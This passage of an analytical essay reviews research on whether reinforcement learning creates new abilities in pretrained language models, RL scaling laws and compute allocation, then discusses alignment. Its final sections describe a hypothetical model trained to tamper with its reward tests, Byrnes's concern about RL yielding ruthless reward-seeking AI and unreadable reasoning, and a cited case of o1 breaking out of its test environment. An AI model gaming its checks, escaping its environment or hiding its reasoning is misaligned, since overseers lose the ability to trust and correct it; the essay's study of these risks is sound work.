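In the second row, the model performed each operation perfectly on its own but never combined them, so RL had no success to reward. With a hundred combined examples, the model succeeded a few times, and RL built on those successes to greatly improve its results at both one attempt and 64. With 300 examples, the model could already solve most of the problems within 64 attempts, so RL mainly made it reliable.

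A third model, Gemma-3-1B, had the same preparation as the model in the second row. It also scored zero on the test problems before RL, but rose to 48% afterwards. Qu found from the training records that the model had solved six of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts at each, and those few successes were enough for RL to build on. So RL can work even when a model's pass@64 on a test is zero.

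On this evidence, RL needs a small signal to amplify, but the result can go well beyond anything the base model would have done in a feasible number of attempts. Qu's experiments don't settle how much the separate skills matter, because a version trained on one operation and 300 combined examples also improved with RL, even though it failed almost every direct test of the other operation.

Qu also cites experiments in which RL widened coverage when applied directly to a pretraining checkpoint, but narrowed it when supervised fine-tuning came first. The order of training may well matter, but it can't fully explain the narrowing, because Yue and colleagues applied RL directly to base models in their maths experiments and coverage still fell.

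### What changes in the model

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, studied a 1.5-billion-parameter model during RL on maths. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks down a network's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. Most of the features that grew stronger concerned layout, such as starting a new step or marking off a formula.

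Here too, a short run of RL mostly taught the model to present its answers properly. Its score rose from 5.0% to 17.5% under strict marking, which required the answer in a particular wrapper, but changed much less under lenient marking, which accepted any correct answer. When the researchers artificially strengthened the layout features in the original model, its strict score rose to 19.2% without RL. Continuing RL for 2,000 steps improved the model's reasoning too, and its lenient score rose from 30.0% to 40.8%.

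In another model of the same size, Du and colleagues found 29 school maths problems that the model got wrong before RL and right afterwards, judging by its single most likely answer. When they sampled the original model 64 times on each problem, it solved all 29 at least once. This isn't very surprising, because 23.5% of its attempts at these problems were correct. The result is good evidence about unreliable performance on easy problems, but not about problems like those in the grammar experiment, where a thousand attempts weren't enough.

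Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, asked how many of a model's choices RL has to change. Their RL-trained version of Qwen3-4B-Base solved 19.3% of 120 AIME problems on the first attempt, compared with 10.0% for the base model. They then let the base model write the answers, but used the RL-trained model's choice wherever the two models' preferred next tokens differed. Replacing about 4% of tokens this way recovered 90.5% of the gain.

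The RL-trained model nearly always began with "Alright", and forcing the base model to do the same recovered 35% of the gain. The word can't have taught the model any mathematics, so it probably works by prompting the model to continue in a style of long, careful reasoning that was already in its training data.

The later choices contributed more, and they are harder to dismiss. An answer written this way had about 6,200 tokens, so 4% is roughly 250 decisions per answer. Using the base model's own most likely token at the same places brought only a small part of the benefit, and so did simple rules for inserting words like "Wait". The RL-trained model therefore made better choices at these points than the base model did on its own. One could describe this as judgement about when to use existing skills, which supports the view that RL mainly makes existing abilities reliable. But learning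 to choose better is also a gain in ability, as it is for a chess player who already knows the rules.

The mixture of the two models also kept more variety. With 256 attempts, it solved 67.5% of the problems, while the RL-trained model alone solved 61.4%. So accuracy can improve without the loss of coverage that Yue and colleagues found, although this method requires running both models at every token.

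### AlphaZero and learning without human text

The clearest evidence that RL can create abilities comes from games. DeepMind's AlphaZero started with random parameters, played against itself without seeing any human games, and became stronger than any human at chess and Go, which Byrnes says took 72 hours of training. It had no pretrained predictor to make reliable, so all of its skill came from RL and the search it used to choose moves. This settles the question for RL in general, but the dispute is about RL applied to pretrained language models.

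Yue and colleagues say that language models differ from game-playing systems in having far more possible actions and in starting from pretraining, which steers them towards sensible text but also makes them unlikely to explore anything else. The number of actions can't be the full explanation, because there are more than 10^400 ways to play the first 200 moves of a game of Go, compared with 10^100 possible answers of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000.

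The more important difference is how often an untrained model succeeds. When two Go players place stones at random, one of them still wins, so AlphaZero received a useful signal from its first game. A random string of tokens is almost never a correct proof, and in Qu's terms, most language tasks give an untrained model no successes to build on. Self-play also keeps the difficulty right, because the opponent improves at the same rate as the learner. Training therefore stays at the edge of the learner's competence, where Zhang, Neubig and Yue found that RL helps most. The rules decide the winner, and a computer can easily play millions of games. Few real tasks have all of these advantages, since nobody can run a business or a clinical trial a million times, for example.

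In *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* (2025), Seungwook Han and colleagues argued that next-token prediction teaches knowledge and reasoning together, which ties a model's reasoning to the kinds of text in which it appeared. In their tests, models that could solve simple algorithmic tasks in common programming languages struggled with the same tasks in obscure ones. They proposed using reinforcement learning from the start to teach a model to reason on artificial tasks of increasing difficulty, then transferring that skill to natural language, with factual knowledge kept in a separate memory.

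Easy artificial tasks would avoid the beginner's problem, because even a random network would sometimes succeed at them. It is much less certain that the resulting skill would transfer to language, and Han and colleagues presented this as a research direction rather than a working system. If it did work, Barak's conclusion would not hold for the new kind of model, because its reasoning would come from RL rather than from a predictor.

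### How far small models can settle the question

Almost all of these experiments used small open models. The largest had 32 billion parameters, and most had fewer than 10 billion. Researchers need to sample from the base model, and the leading laboratories don't release theirs. Researchers also have to pay for thousands of attempts per problem. So there is no public comparison of this kind for a leading model of 2026, and it's risky to assume that such a model would behave like a 7-billion-parameter one.

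The RL runs were also short. The table from Yue and colleagues ends at 450 steps, while the combined moves in the grammar experiment began to spread only after thousands. Microsoft AI (2026) reports that its model, MAI-Thinking-1, improved steadily over many thousands of RL steps. But the training curves for competition maths and programming show pass@1, so we can't tell from them whether the model solved new problems or became more reliable on ones it could already solve. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more RL would eventually make a model outperform its base at every *k*.

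A larger base model could shift the answer in either direction. It solves more problems at least occasionally, which gives RL more successes to start from, including on tasks where a small model would never earn a reward. But it also has less room to improve on familiar tasks. These studies mostly leave out long agentic tasks, where Yue and colleagues thought RL might find something new. Those are also the tasks where a small improvement per step makes the most difference to the overall result.

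## How capability grows with reinforcement learning, agentic training and inference

RL usually raises a model's pass@1, whether by adding abilities or by making existing ones reliable. If more RL compute keeps raising pass@1, Barak's first premise extends to RL. His conclusion about the predictor then gets weaker, because more of what a finished model can do depends on a stage that rewards success instead of prediction.

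### An S-curve with a ceiling

The largest public study of how RL scales is by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, who used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. In most of their experiments, they trained a model with 8 billion parameters on maths problems. Every 100 steps they had it attempt 1,000 problems kept out of training, 16 times each, and recorded the average pass rate. The pass rate followed an S-curve:

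R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is the RL compute, R₀ is the pass rate before RL, and A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how sharply the pass rate rises around that point. The table shows the curve for invented constants, with a starting pass rate of 20%, a ceiling of 60% and a midpoint of 1,000 GPU-hours.

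| RL compute (GPU-hours) | Pass rate if B = 1 | Pass rate if B = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| 1,000 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| 10,000 | 56.4% | 59.6% |
| 100,000 | 59.6% | 60.0% |

Near the ceiling, this curve behaves like the scaling law for loss. With B = 1, the last tenfold increase in compute cuts the distance to the ceiling from 3.6 points to 0.4, much as each tenfold increase in pretraining compute removes a fixed fraction of the loss above the floor. But Khatri and colleagues found that an ordinary power law predicted poorly where a run would level off. When they fitted both curves to roughly the first half of a 100,000 GPU-hour run, the power law implied an eventual pass rate of 100% and the S-curve implied 64.5%. The run levelled off near 65%.

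The floor in the Chinchilla law depends only on the text, whereas the RL ceiling depends on how the developer trains. In one early comparison, calculating the network's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61%, though the same fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model once the researchers had improved the rest of the recipe. Using larger batches and letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 also raised the ceiling. Both changes slowed progress at first, so a developer who compared recipes on short runs would have picked the one with the lower ceiling. A fitted ceiling therefore applies to one model trained in one way, not to RL in general.

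Khatri and colleagues' forecasts covered a modest range. They typically fitted a curve to the first half of a run and predicted the second half, whereas the Marin team forecast a pretraining loss from runs with 300 times less compute. Khatri and colleagues also tested the model on the same kind of problems it had trained on.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, checked whether such forecasts hold for other kinds of problem. They trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 48,000 maths problems and another on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted the S-curve to the first 200 steps, along with a simpler law in which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. The two laws were almost indistinguishable over that range. By step 350, after nearly twice the compute, the maths-only model had stayed closer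 to the simpler law, while the other model had levelled off as the S-curve predicted. Both laws forecast maths scores well but were less reliable for coding and planning. Doubling the compute is a weak test of either law, because on a logarithmic scale it is less than a third of a tenfold increase.

Two RL runs with the same total compute can use it in quite different ways. In pretraining, developers mainly choose between a larger model and more text. In RL, they also have to divide compute between generating attempts, learning from them and, in some methods, running a second model to score them. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm and Kao, 2026) compared such divisions at similar total compute. For a 3-billion-parameter model with simple automatic rewards, using about 72% of the compute for learning usually gave the best training reward. When a second model scored the reasoning,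 the best share was about 44%, because the scoring used part of the compute. On two standard maths tests with 500 questions in total, however, the best versions under the five reward systems all scored between 69.8% and 71.4%, a gap so small that it could easily be chance. The study therefore doesn't show that the division mattered much to the final scores.

### Pretraining and RL together in chess models

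Khatri and colleagues also trained a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, which overtook the 8-billion-parameter model using a sixth of the RL compute. So the gain from RL depends on the starting model, but two models are too few to show how. Repeating pretraining and RL at many scales would take too much compute with ordinary language models.

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) got around this by training small language models on chess. Chess has few possible moves, a computer can check each one, and millions of recorded games are available. They wrote each move as four tokens from a vocabulary of only 81. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict the next token in human games from the website Lichess.

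The researchers then taught the models to reason in chess moves instead of words. For each puzzle, a pretrained model generated several continuations of the game. The researchers merged these into a tree, wrote the tree out as a sequence of moves and put the correct solution at the end. Fine-tuning on these examples taught a model to consider several lines of play before choosing one. In the RL stage, the model played one move at a time and saw the opponent's reply after each correct move. It earned a reward of 1 if every move matched the solution and 0 otherwise.

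The main experiments covered 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, using models of four sizes from 20 million to 680 million parameters. Few of the RL runs were long enough to approach a ceiling, so the researchers used a straight-line approximation to the S-curve:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C_RL − log₁₀ C_ref)

R is pass@1 after RL, C_RL is the RL compute, and C_ref is a fixed reference amount of 10^20 FLOP. f(L) is pass@1 when C_RL equals C_ref, and it rises as the pretraining loss L falls. g(N, T) is the number of points pass@1 gains from each tenfold increase in RL compute. It grows with the number of pretraining tokens T and, more weakly, with the number of parameters N.

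Suppose two versions of a model differ only in how long they were pretrained. The version with shorter pretraining scores 30% after 10^20 FLOP of RL and gains 5 points with each tenfold increase in RL compute. The version with longer pretraining scores 40% after the same amount of RL and gains 8 points with each tenfold increase.

| RL compute (FLOP) | Shorter pretraining | Longer pretraining | Gap |
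|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 20% | 24% | 4 points |
| 10^19 | 25% | 32% | 7 points |
| 10^20 | 30% | 40% | 10 points |

The gap more than doubles during RL, although neither model gets any more pretraining. One could credit the extra six points to pretraining, because it made the RL more productive, or to RL, because they appeared only during RL. The same problem of dividing credit between stages arose earlier, and here it follows from a law fitted to real training runs.

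The models' ranking by pretraining loss closely matched their ranking by fitted score after RL, with a correlation of 0.93 at 10^16 FLOP of RL and 0.99 at 10^20. Scores measured before RL followed pretraining loss less closely. Some of the benefit of pretraining therefore appears only after RL, as Cursor also found with its programming models. The slope, or gain per tenfold increase, was harder to predict, and its correlation with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens was 0.84. The slope also stopped following the pattern on easy puzzles, where strong models had little left to gain, so the researchers fit the law to puzzles of intermediate difficulty and present it as a local trend.

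### How much compute RL should get

With a fixed compute budget, a longer pretraining run leaves less compute for RL. Shen and colleagues looked for the split that gave the best pass@1 at each budget. For the 20-million-parameter model, RL's best share of compute rose from 5% at small budgets to 32% at large ones. The model was too weak to benefit from much RL at small budgets, but as the budget grew, further pretraining brought smaller gains and additional compute became more useful for RL.

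Part of that rise may come from fixing the model at 20 million parameters, since a network that small soon gains little from more text. The researchers also used their fitted law to predict the best split when model size can grow with the budget. In those predictions, RL's best share rose only from about 20%, where the best model had 50 million parameters, to about 28%, where it had 680 million. The ratio of pretraining tokens to parameters stayed close to what the Chinchilla law recommends.

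These results are evidence against putting nearly all compute into pretraining, a practice Barak observed in 2023 but did not recommend. They still give pretraining more than two-thirds of the compute. The exact percentages may not apply to language models, because text contains far more to learn than the moves of one game. They are also shares of FLOP, and RL usually performs fewer FLOP per GPU-hour than pretraining, so its share of GPU time would probably be higher.

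The best division of compute between pretraining and RL also depends on the measure. RL raised pass@1 throughout training. Pass@16 rose sharply at first in the smallest model but stayed nearly flat in the larger ones and sometimes fell slightly. More pretraining was often a better way to raise pass@16 than more RL. A developer who wants a model to solve a problem on the first attempt should therefore give RL a larger share of the compute than one who can check many attempts and keep the best.

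### What RL did on easy and hard puzzles

Because every action in chess is a legal move, Shen and colleagues could compare the probability of each move before and after RL. On easy puzzles, RL mostly raised the probability of correct moves that were already among the model's top three choices. On hard puzzles, it more often lifted a correct move into the top three from a probability below 5%, but it also more often reinforced a wrong first choice while the correct move stayed outside the top three. Pass@1 can therefore rise while pass@16 hardly changes, because the model starts to solve some puzzles but becomes more likely to repeat its mistakes on others.

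The researchers describe the rescued moves as nearly absent before RL, but that is a loose label for anything below 5%. A move with a 4% chance of appearing in each attempt would turn up at least once in 16 attempts about 48% of the time. The result is good evidence that RL does more than strengthen a model's most likely answers, but it is weaker evidence of new abilities than the grammar experiment, where a thousand attempts before RL had all failed.

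The models' written reasoning also came to include more alternatives at each point and better moves for both sides, but it hardly extended further ahead. The models still had difficulty with continuations of more than five moves.

To test whether the scaling pattern extends beyond chess, the researchers pretrained a language model with 1 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens, most of them from mathematical web pages. They saved 14 versions during pretraining, fine-tuned each in the same way on worked solutions, and then trained each with RL on about 25,000 maths problems. As in chess, versions with lower pretraining loss scored higher after RL, and those with more pretraining tokens gained more from each tenfold increase in RL compute. The experiment used only one model size, so it could not test how size affects that gain, and the pretraining text was far more mathematical than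 usual.

### RL without pretraining

RL can follow a scaling law even without a pretrained predictor. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents from scratch in two video games, Starpilot and Craftax. Average game score did not extrapolate well, because a game's designers decide how many points each achievement earns, and those points may not reflect what the agent has learned.

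The researchers therefore had every pair of agents play the same set of levels and counted the higher score on each level as a win. They then calculated Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare their strength. For each tenfold increase in compute, the best rating rose by about 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax. On the usual Elo scale, an agent trained with ten times the compute would beat the weaker one on about 80% of levels. The researchers made forecasts for up to 100 times the compute they had used to fit the law, much further than in the language-model studies. As with exact match and emergent abilities, finding a predictable trend depended on choosing a suitable measure.

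The trend was not fully regular, since in one part of the range in Craftax the best model size fell as compute rose. Zheng and colleagues connect this to a known problem in RL, in which an agent that has learned one part of a task mostly gathers experience of that part and learns the rest slowly. They doubt that every RL environment has a scaling law. Unlike in pretraining, the data a model learns from in RL depends on its own behaviour, and so on what it has already learned.

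### Separating better training from longer thinking

A reasoning model differs from its predecessor in having had RL and in writing a much longer chain of thought before it answers. The developer pays for the RL once but pays for the longer chain of thought every time somebody uses the model, so it matters which of the two causes the improvement.

Anson Ho and Arden Berg measured the combined effect in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025). They asked how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. On three tests of science and maths, early reasoning models gave a gain equivalent to about ten times the pretraining compute. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* compares this gain to the invention of the transformer, at least on some benchmarks. According to Toby Ord, Ho and Berg attributed about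 half of the gain to the training and half to the longer chains of thought.

Ord used the same data but divided the improvement differently between training and longer thinking. He compared Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumed was its starting point. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of tokens it wrote. Ord extended this line down to the number of tokens that the older model used. He used the older model's distance below the line to estimate how much training had added at equal length, and attributed the rest of the improvement to longer thinking.

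| Test | Gain at equal length | Further gain from longer thinking | Share from longer thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest problems | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Mock AIME (competition maths) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The two splits differ partly because they treat the reasoning model's answers without separate thinking differently. Ho and Berg compared the older model with the reasoning model with its separate thinking switched off. But the reasoning model still wrote about twice as much in its ordinary answers, so their estimate of the effect of training included some of the effect of longer thinking. Ord's method corrects for this. His assumption about the starting model probably doesn't weaken his conclusion, because any other improvements to Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have made the effect of training look larger than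 it was.

More seriously, most of the gain from longer thinking may also require RL. Suppose the older model scored 50% on the hardest MATH problems and the reasoning model 84%. If the older model had written as many tokens as the reasoning model, it might have used them poorly and scored only 52%. The table counts RL first, which credits RL with 6 points and longer thinking with 28. Counting longer thinking first would credit it with 2 points and RL with 32. Ord accepts that RL taught the model to use longer chains well, so his percentages are best read as showing how much of the improvement disappears if users won't pay for the extra tokens, not how much the model would have improved without RL.

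### Ord's comparison of RL and inference compute

Ord also compared the gains from increasing RL compute and inference compute. When OpenAI announced o1, it published charts of the model's accuracy on AIME problems against each. OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes, but each chart appeared to cover a hundredfold increase. With 100 times more inference compute, accuracy rose from about 20% to 80%. With 100 times more RL compute, it rose from about 33% to 66%, roughly half as many points. At that rate, RL compute would need to grow 10,000-fold to match the gain from 100 times more inference compute. A later chart for o3 fits this estimate, with accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute.

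These gains added little to total training compute while RL was a tiny part of it. If RL grows from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute, the total rises by only about 9%. Once RL matches pretraining, as it appears to have done for Grok 4 based on a chart from xAI, another tenfold increase in RL makes the total 5.5 times larger. Ord estimated that it would take a million times more RL compute to match the effect of the hundredfold increase in pretraining compute between two GPT generations.

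That last figure is uncertain because it comes from multiplying the ratio in OpenAI's charts by a rough conversion between pretraining and inference compute, then extrapolating far beyond any RL run so far. The charts cover only competition maths and two models from one developer. Khatri and colleagues found that the training recipe strongly affects both how fast performance improves and where it levels off, so later developers may get more from the same RL compute than OpenAI did with o1.

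Ord suggested that the poor returns reflect how little information RL provides per FLOP. One reader pointed out that this can't explain a shallower slope. If every RL FLOP were a ten-thousandth as useful, developers would need 10,000 times more compute to reach any given score, but each further tenfold increase would add just as many points. The slope would flatten only if RL became less efficient as it went on.

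Longer attempts could have that effect. Ord replied that attempts in DeepSeek's R1 experiments grew longer roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. Total compute then grows with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times more compute allows only ten times more steps. If the score rises with the logarithm of the number of steps, these longer attempts halve its slope against the logarithm of compute. The reader thought better data could reduce other causes, such as overfitting to too few problems. He guessed that RL needs 1.5 to 2 times as many tenfold increases in compute as pretraining for the same gain, whereas Ord's estimate implies three times as many.

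Another objection is that extra thinking eventually stops helping, and RL raises the level at which it stops. Even with 100 times more tokens, a base model might never solve a problem that a model with heavy RL training can solve. Estimates of how much inference compute RL can replace apply only where both still improve results, so they leave out the problems for which RL is most needed. Ord replied that this is compatible with his main point, because developers would still have to pay for the long chains of thought that RL made useful.

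RL should get more than a negligible share of compute even if its return is as low as Ord estimates. If a tenfold increase in RL compute is worth a third as much as one in pretraining, the logarithmic formula used earlier for laboratories' budgets gives RL a quarter of the total. That is within the 20% to 28% range that Shen and colleagues predicted for chess, although the agreement may be a coincidence.

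### Agentic training on a fixed base

Barak's conclusion is about agents, so the most relevant experiment would start from one pretrained model, add different amounts of agentic training and measure performance on long tasks. The chess puzzles resemble small agentic tasks, because the model moves, sees the reply and moves again. RL made the models better at choosing among candidate moves but not much better at planning far ahead. Real agentic work has many more possible actions than the puzzles, and a wrong action doesn't always end the attempt.

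Cheng and colleagues kept the base model fixed and tested whether RL on one kind of problem helps with others. This matters for agents because developers can't train on every job a user might want. In BoxNet, a planning puzzle about moving boxes, the Qwen model's pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% after RL on maths alone, and its pass@1024 rose from 34% to 51%. On most other tests, especially in maths, pass@1024 fell even when pass@1 rose, as Yue and colleagues had found. BoxNet may have been different because the model so rarely solved it before RL.

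They sorted the Qwen model's solutions by method to see what RL had changed. After RL, the model used fewer methods per question, 2.66 on average instead of 3.24. Yet in about 13% of its answers, it used a method that had not appeared in any of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. In one programming problem, the base model always compared positions pair by pair, while the RL-trained model usually used a faster search. The base model might still have found the faster search if given more than 16 attempts, but the change shows that practice on maths can affect how a model approaches programming.

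The transfer was unpredictable, however. Adding coding problems to the training improved coding scores but did not always help in other subjects. The same maths training had opposite effects on Qwen and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model on many tasks outside maths. RL compute alone therefore predicts performance poorly on tasks unlike those in training. A developer who wants a capable agent probably has to train it on a wide range of agentic tasks.

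Companies do train on such tasks, and some have released several models built on the same base, as Cursor did with Composer 1 and Composer 1.5. If a later release scores higher on tests of software work or tool use, its developer must have added the improvement after the original pretraining. It is much harder to tell how much of the improvement came from RL.

Agentic mid-training, like Composer 2's, is the most awkward complication. For a model pretrained on 15 trillion tokens, another 300 billion would be only 2% more text, but all of it could be about the work the model will later do. A release with this stage and one without it don't really start RL from the same model. The chess results suggest that this difference would also affect how fast the model improves during RL, so we can't simply subtract the effect of mid-training from the final score.

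Distillation can distort estimates of how much RL added. Comparing DeepSeek's V3 with R1 understates the effect of RL, because V3 had already learned some of its reasoning from models in the R1 series. Comparing V3.2 with its base could overstate the effect, because the final model got some of its gains by imitating the specialist models.

Agents also use far more inference compute than chatbots. A later release may score higher because its developer allows it more steps, gives it better tools, or runs several attempts and keeps the best. To separate these effects, a developer would have to test each version with the same tools and token limit, and release versions with and without mid-training. Comparisons between commercial models show that work after pretraining can greatly change what a model does on long tasks, but not how much of the change came from acting and receiving rewards.

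### Why progress sped up after April 2024

If RL and longer thinking matter as much as these experiments suggest, overall progress should have sped up when developers adopted them. The best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index did start rising faster at roughly that time. *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* estimates that it rose about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, an increase of roughly 90%. METR's time horizons also grew faster, by about 40%, from October 2024.

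The dates don't match exactly, since OpenAI released the first version of o1 in September 2024, about five months after the estimated turning point in the index. The estimate might be off by a few months, or developers might have first improved their models in other ways, such as better data and distillation. The slower rate before the turning point is also uncertain, because Epoch AI advises caution with index values from before 2023.

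Even a perfect match in timing would not separate the effects of RL from those of inference compute, since reasoning models achieve their high scores by thinking for longer. The index may also have sped up more than performance on other kinds of work, because RL works best where a computer can check the answer and the benchmarks behind the index probably lean towards maths and reasoning.

The pattern across subjects is better evidence of what caused the acceleration than its date is. RL with verifiable rewards should help more with hard maths than with recalling facts, whereas larger pretraining runs should help with both. In Zhang and colleagues' results, maths improved and knowledge hardly did. We would expect this if post-training and longer thinking had driven much of the acceleration, though better maths data in pretraining could have produced some of the pattern.

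## What follows for alignment, forecasts and regulation

Even if most of a model's intelligence comes from pretraining, any conclusion about how to make AI safe, how fast it will improve or how to regulate it needs at least one more premise. The growth of RL has made several of those premises harder to defend.

### Aligning the part with the goals

Aligning an AI system means getting it to pursue the goals its developers or users intend. Barak argued in 2023 that a pretrained predictor has no goals to align, and that goals come from whatever directs it, such as fine-tuning or a prompt. He concluded that the part that needs aligning is separate from the part that provides the intelligence, and he found this hopeful because the directing part could be much smaller and easier to work with. He did not think this made alignment easy, because a system without goals can still do harm, just as a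 very fast forklift can kill someone. We also do not understand which biases a predictor picks up from its training text.

The shares of compute support this conclusion only if prediction produces no goals and the training that adds goals leaves most of the system's abilities in the predictor.

In *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"*, Barak also concluded that if many agents get most of their intelligence from the same predictor, a malicious one has no automatic advantage over the rest. He therefore thought a world of many competing agents was more likely than one with a single dominant agent, though not necessarily safer. This assumes that rivals can use an equally good predictor, but a laboratory that keeps its best model to itself has an advantage over them. Even agents built on the same base model can differ greatly when developers put as much compute into post-training as Cursor reports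 for Composer 1.5. Agents with a common base may also share its flaws and fail in the same situations.

### Kokotajlo on intelligence and agency

In the comments under his essay, Barak said that intelligence and agency are independent. Kokotajlo replied that this depends on what "independent" means. He saw no contradiction in a system having a lot of one and little of the other, but he thought the two were correlated in practice because the main ways of producing either tend to produce both. A network trained to accomplish varied, difficult tasks becomes an agent and also learns a good deal about the world.

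Kokotajlo accepted that training on prediction mostly gives a model intelligence without agency, but argued that people can easily turn a predictor into an agent and that competition gives them a reason to. His example was AutoGPT, a 2023 program that repeatedly prompted a language model to plan and carry out the steps of a task.

He also thought that unlimited training on prediction would eventually produce an agent anyway, especially if the model was predicting the actions of earlier versions of itself. Developers have since come fairly close to that case with agentic mid-training, in which models predict records of agents at work.

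This helps to explain why Kokotajlo said Barak's claim was probably less interesting or less true than Barak thought. Kokotajlo didn't list the conclusions he had in mind, but a natural reading is that his objection depends on what Barak meant. If Barak meant only that most of the compute goes into a predictor, he was right in 2023, but that isn't very reassuring when brief fine-tuning can turn the predictor into a capable agent. If he meant that an agent's dangerous abilities stay in a part without goals, that would be reassuring, but it is much less certain.

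### Gwern on tools and agents

Barak was answering an argument from Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. The philanthropist Holden Karnofsky described a tool AI as one that calculates which action would score best on some measure and shows the result to a person. An agent AI makes the same calculation and then takes the action.

Gwern expects agents to win commercially because people are slow. If a human check takes half the time of each trading decision, even an infinitely fast algorithm can only double the speed. Human checks can also make the results worse. In chess tournaments where people played with computer assistance, the human players at first chose most of the moves. From about 2007, victories increasingly came from exploiting the opposing human's mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

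Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. A system that can act can choose which data to learn from, how long to work on a problem and when to look something up. It can also do whatever a tool does, by taking no action except to answer. This last argument implies that the best possible agent is at least as good as the best possible tool, provided it has enough data to learn when not to act, but not that a laboratory with a fixed budget gets more intelligence by training an agent from the start.

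Barak's reply depends on that difference. He saw specialisation rather than competition, because training on fixed text is hard to beat as a way to turn FLOP into intelligence. Gwern's view of RL is fairly close to this. He calls it a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch, but the least bad way to learn to control something complex.

Barak and Gwern each anticipated part of how developers now build agents. Developers start with a predictor, as Barak expected, then use RL to teach it when to keep thinking, change its approach or use a tool. Gwern thought choices like these would make agents more intelligent. These choices now affect a model's scores on capability tests, so it's hard to treat agency as something added after the model's intelligence is complete.

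### When RL has shaped the planning

Barak's separation is clearest when a fixed predictor receives a prompt, because a developer can change the prompt without changing the predictor. It is less clear when RL has trained the model to plan. In the 20-step task discussed earlier, the model had almost no chance of success without RL. Suppose the same training also taught the model to tamper with the tests that decide its reward. Undoing the RL would remove the tampering, but also the ability to complete the task. In this model, the part that needs aligning accounts for much of the capability, even if training it took only a small share of the compute.

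The experiment in which an RL-trained version of Qwen3-4B corrected a few of the base model's tokens comes closest to separating the two parts. The RL-trained model could be called the driver, but it was a complete network with adjusted parameters, so it was no smaller or easier to inspect than the base model. Its corrections also supplied better decisions about how to solve maths problems, not a goal for the base model to pursue.

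Goals and planning might still be separable in a weaker sense, if a developer can change an RL-trained model's goal without making it worse at planning. Researchers could test this by training a model on long tasks with RL, giving it a different goal through a little further training, and measuring how well it plans on new tasks. If it planned as well as before and the old goal never reappeared, Barak's idea would still be useful for alignment. The RL studies by Yue, Shen and their colleagues don't answer this question because they measured how well models solve problems, not what goals they have.

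### Imitation, RL and readable reasoning

Steven Byrnes agrees with Barak that models' capabilities still come mostly from imitation, but he worries about what will happen as RL grows. In July 2026 he proposed a rule of thumb that capability from imitation tends to keep a model's behaviour within the human range, whereas capability from RL tends to make the model pursue reward ruthlessly. RL has this effect because it reinforces whatever earns a high score. His *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* describes the extreme case, a superintelligent AI that would lie, cheat and steal whenever it gained by doing so. His *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI* excludes today's language models from this warning because they don't choose their actions primarily by RL and search.

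Byrnes's example of imitation going wrong is Sydney, the 2023 Bing chatbot, which he says was trained with pretraining and supervised fine-tuning but no RL. He considers it badly misaligned, but in a recognisably human way. One chatbot is weak evidence for a general rule, though there is a plausible reason for it.

Byrnes applies the same reasoning to the chain of thought. A model that imitates human text will write reasoning that people can read. In RL, the reward usually depends only on the result, so nothing keeps the reasoning readable. If imitation continues to supply most of the capability, developers may be able to keep checking models' reasoning for signs of trouble. This also assumes that the written reasoning reflects what determined the answer. As one of his readers pointed out, a readable chain of thought can still be incomplete or misleading.

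Another reader argued that the readability of a model's reasoning depends on which training stage gets the compute, regardless of which stage produces the capability. A transformer carries a long argument forward mainly by writing it down. This design suits pretraining because the network can process every position in a text at once. A private memory updated at each token would make pretraining much slower, because the network would have to work through the text in order. During RL the model already generates one token at a time, so a private memory would slow training less. As RL takes a larger share of compute, developers therefore have less reason to keep a design that makes models reason in words.

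A small amount of RL may be enough to set a model's goals, which is the strongest objection to taking comfort from the fact that models learn mostly by imitation. Barak describes the ideal predictor as a perfect actor that can play any character. Choosing one of a thousand characters takes only about ten bits of information, which RL could supply in a few dozen attempts. Almost everything the model knows would still come from pretraining, but RL would determine what the model uses that knowledge for. The same arithmetic supports Barak's hope, since a little training towards a good goal might also be enough.

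Byrnes replies that pretraining affects goals too. A base model given "I'm cold" may continue with a plan to put on a coat, and a model that can use tools can carry out such a plan. But he accepts that RL can dilute the good behaviour that comes from imitation, and he doesn't know how quickly. He also concedes that if a comparatively small amount of RL has already caused obvious problems, models trained with much more of it are a worry. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, gives a possible example, in which OpenAI's o1 broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. It argues that training AIs to be more effective tends to make them more driven, whatever their developers intend.

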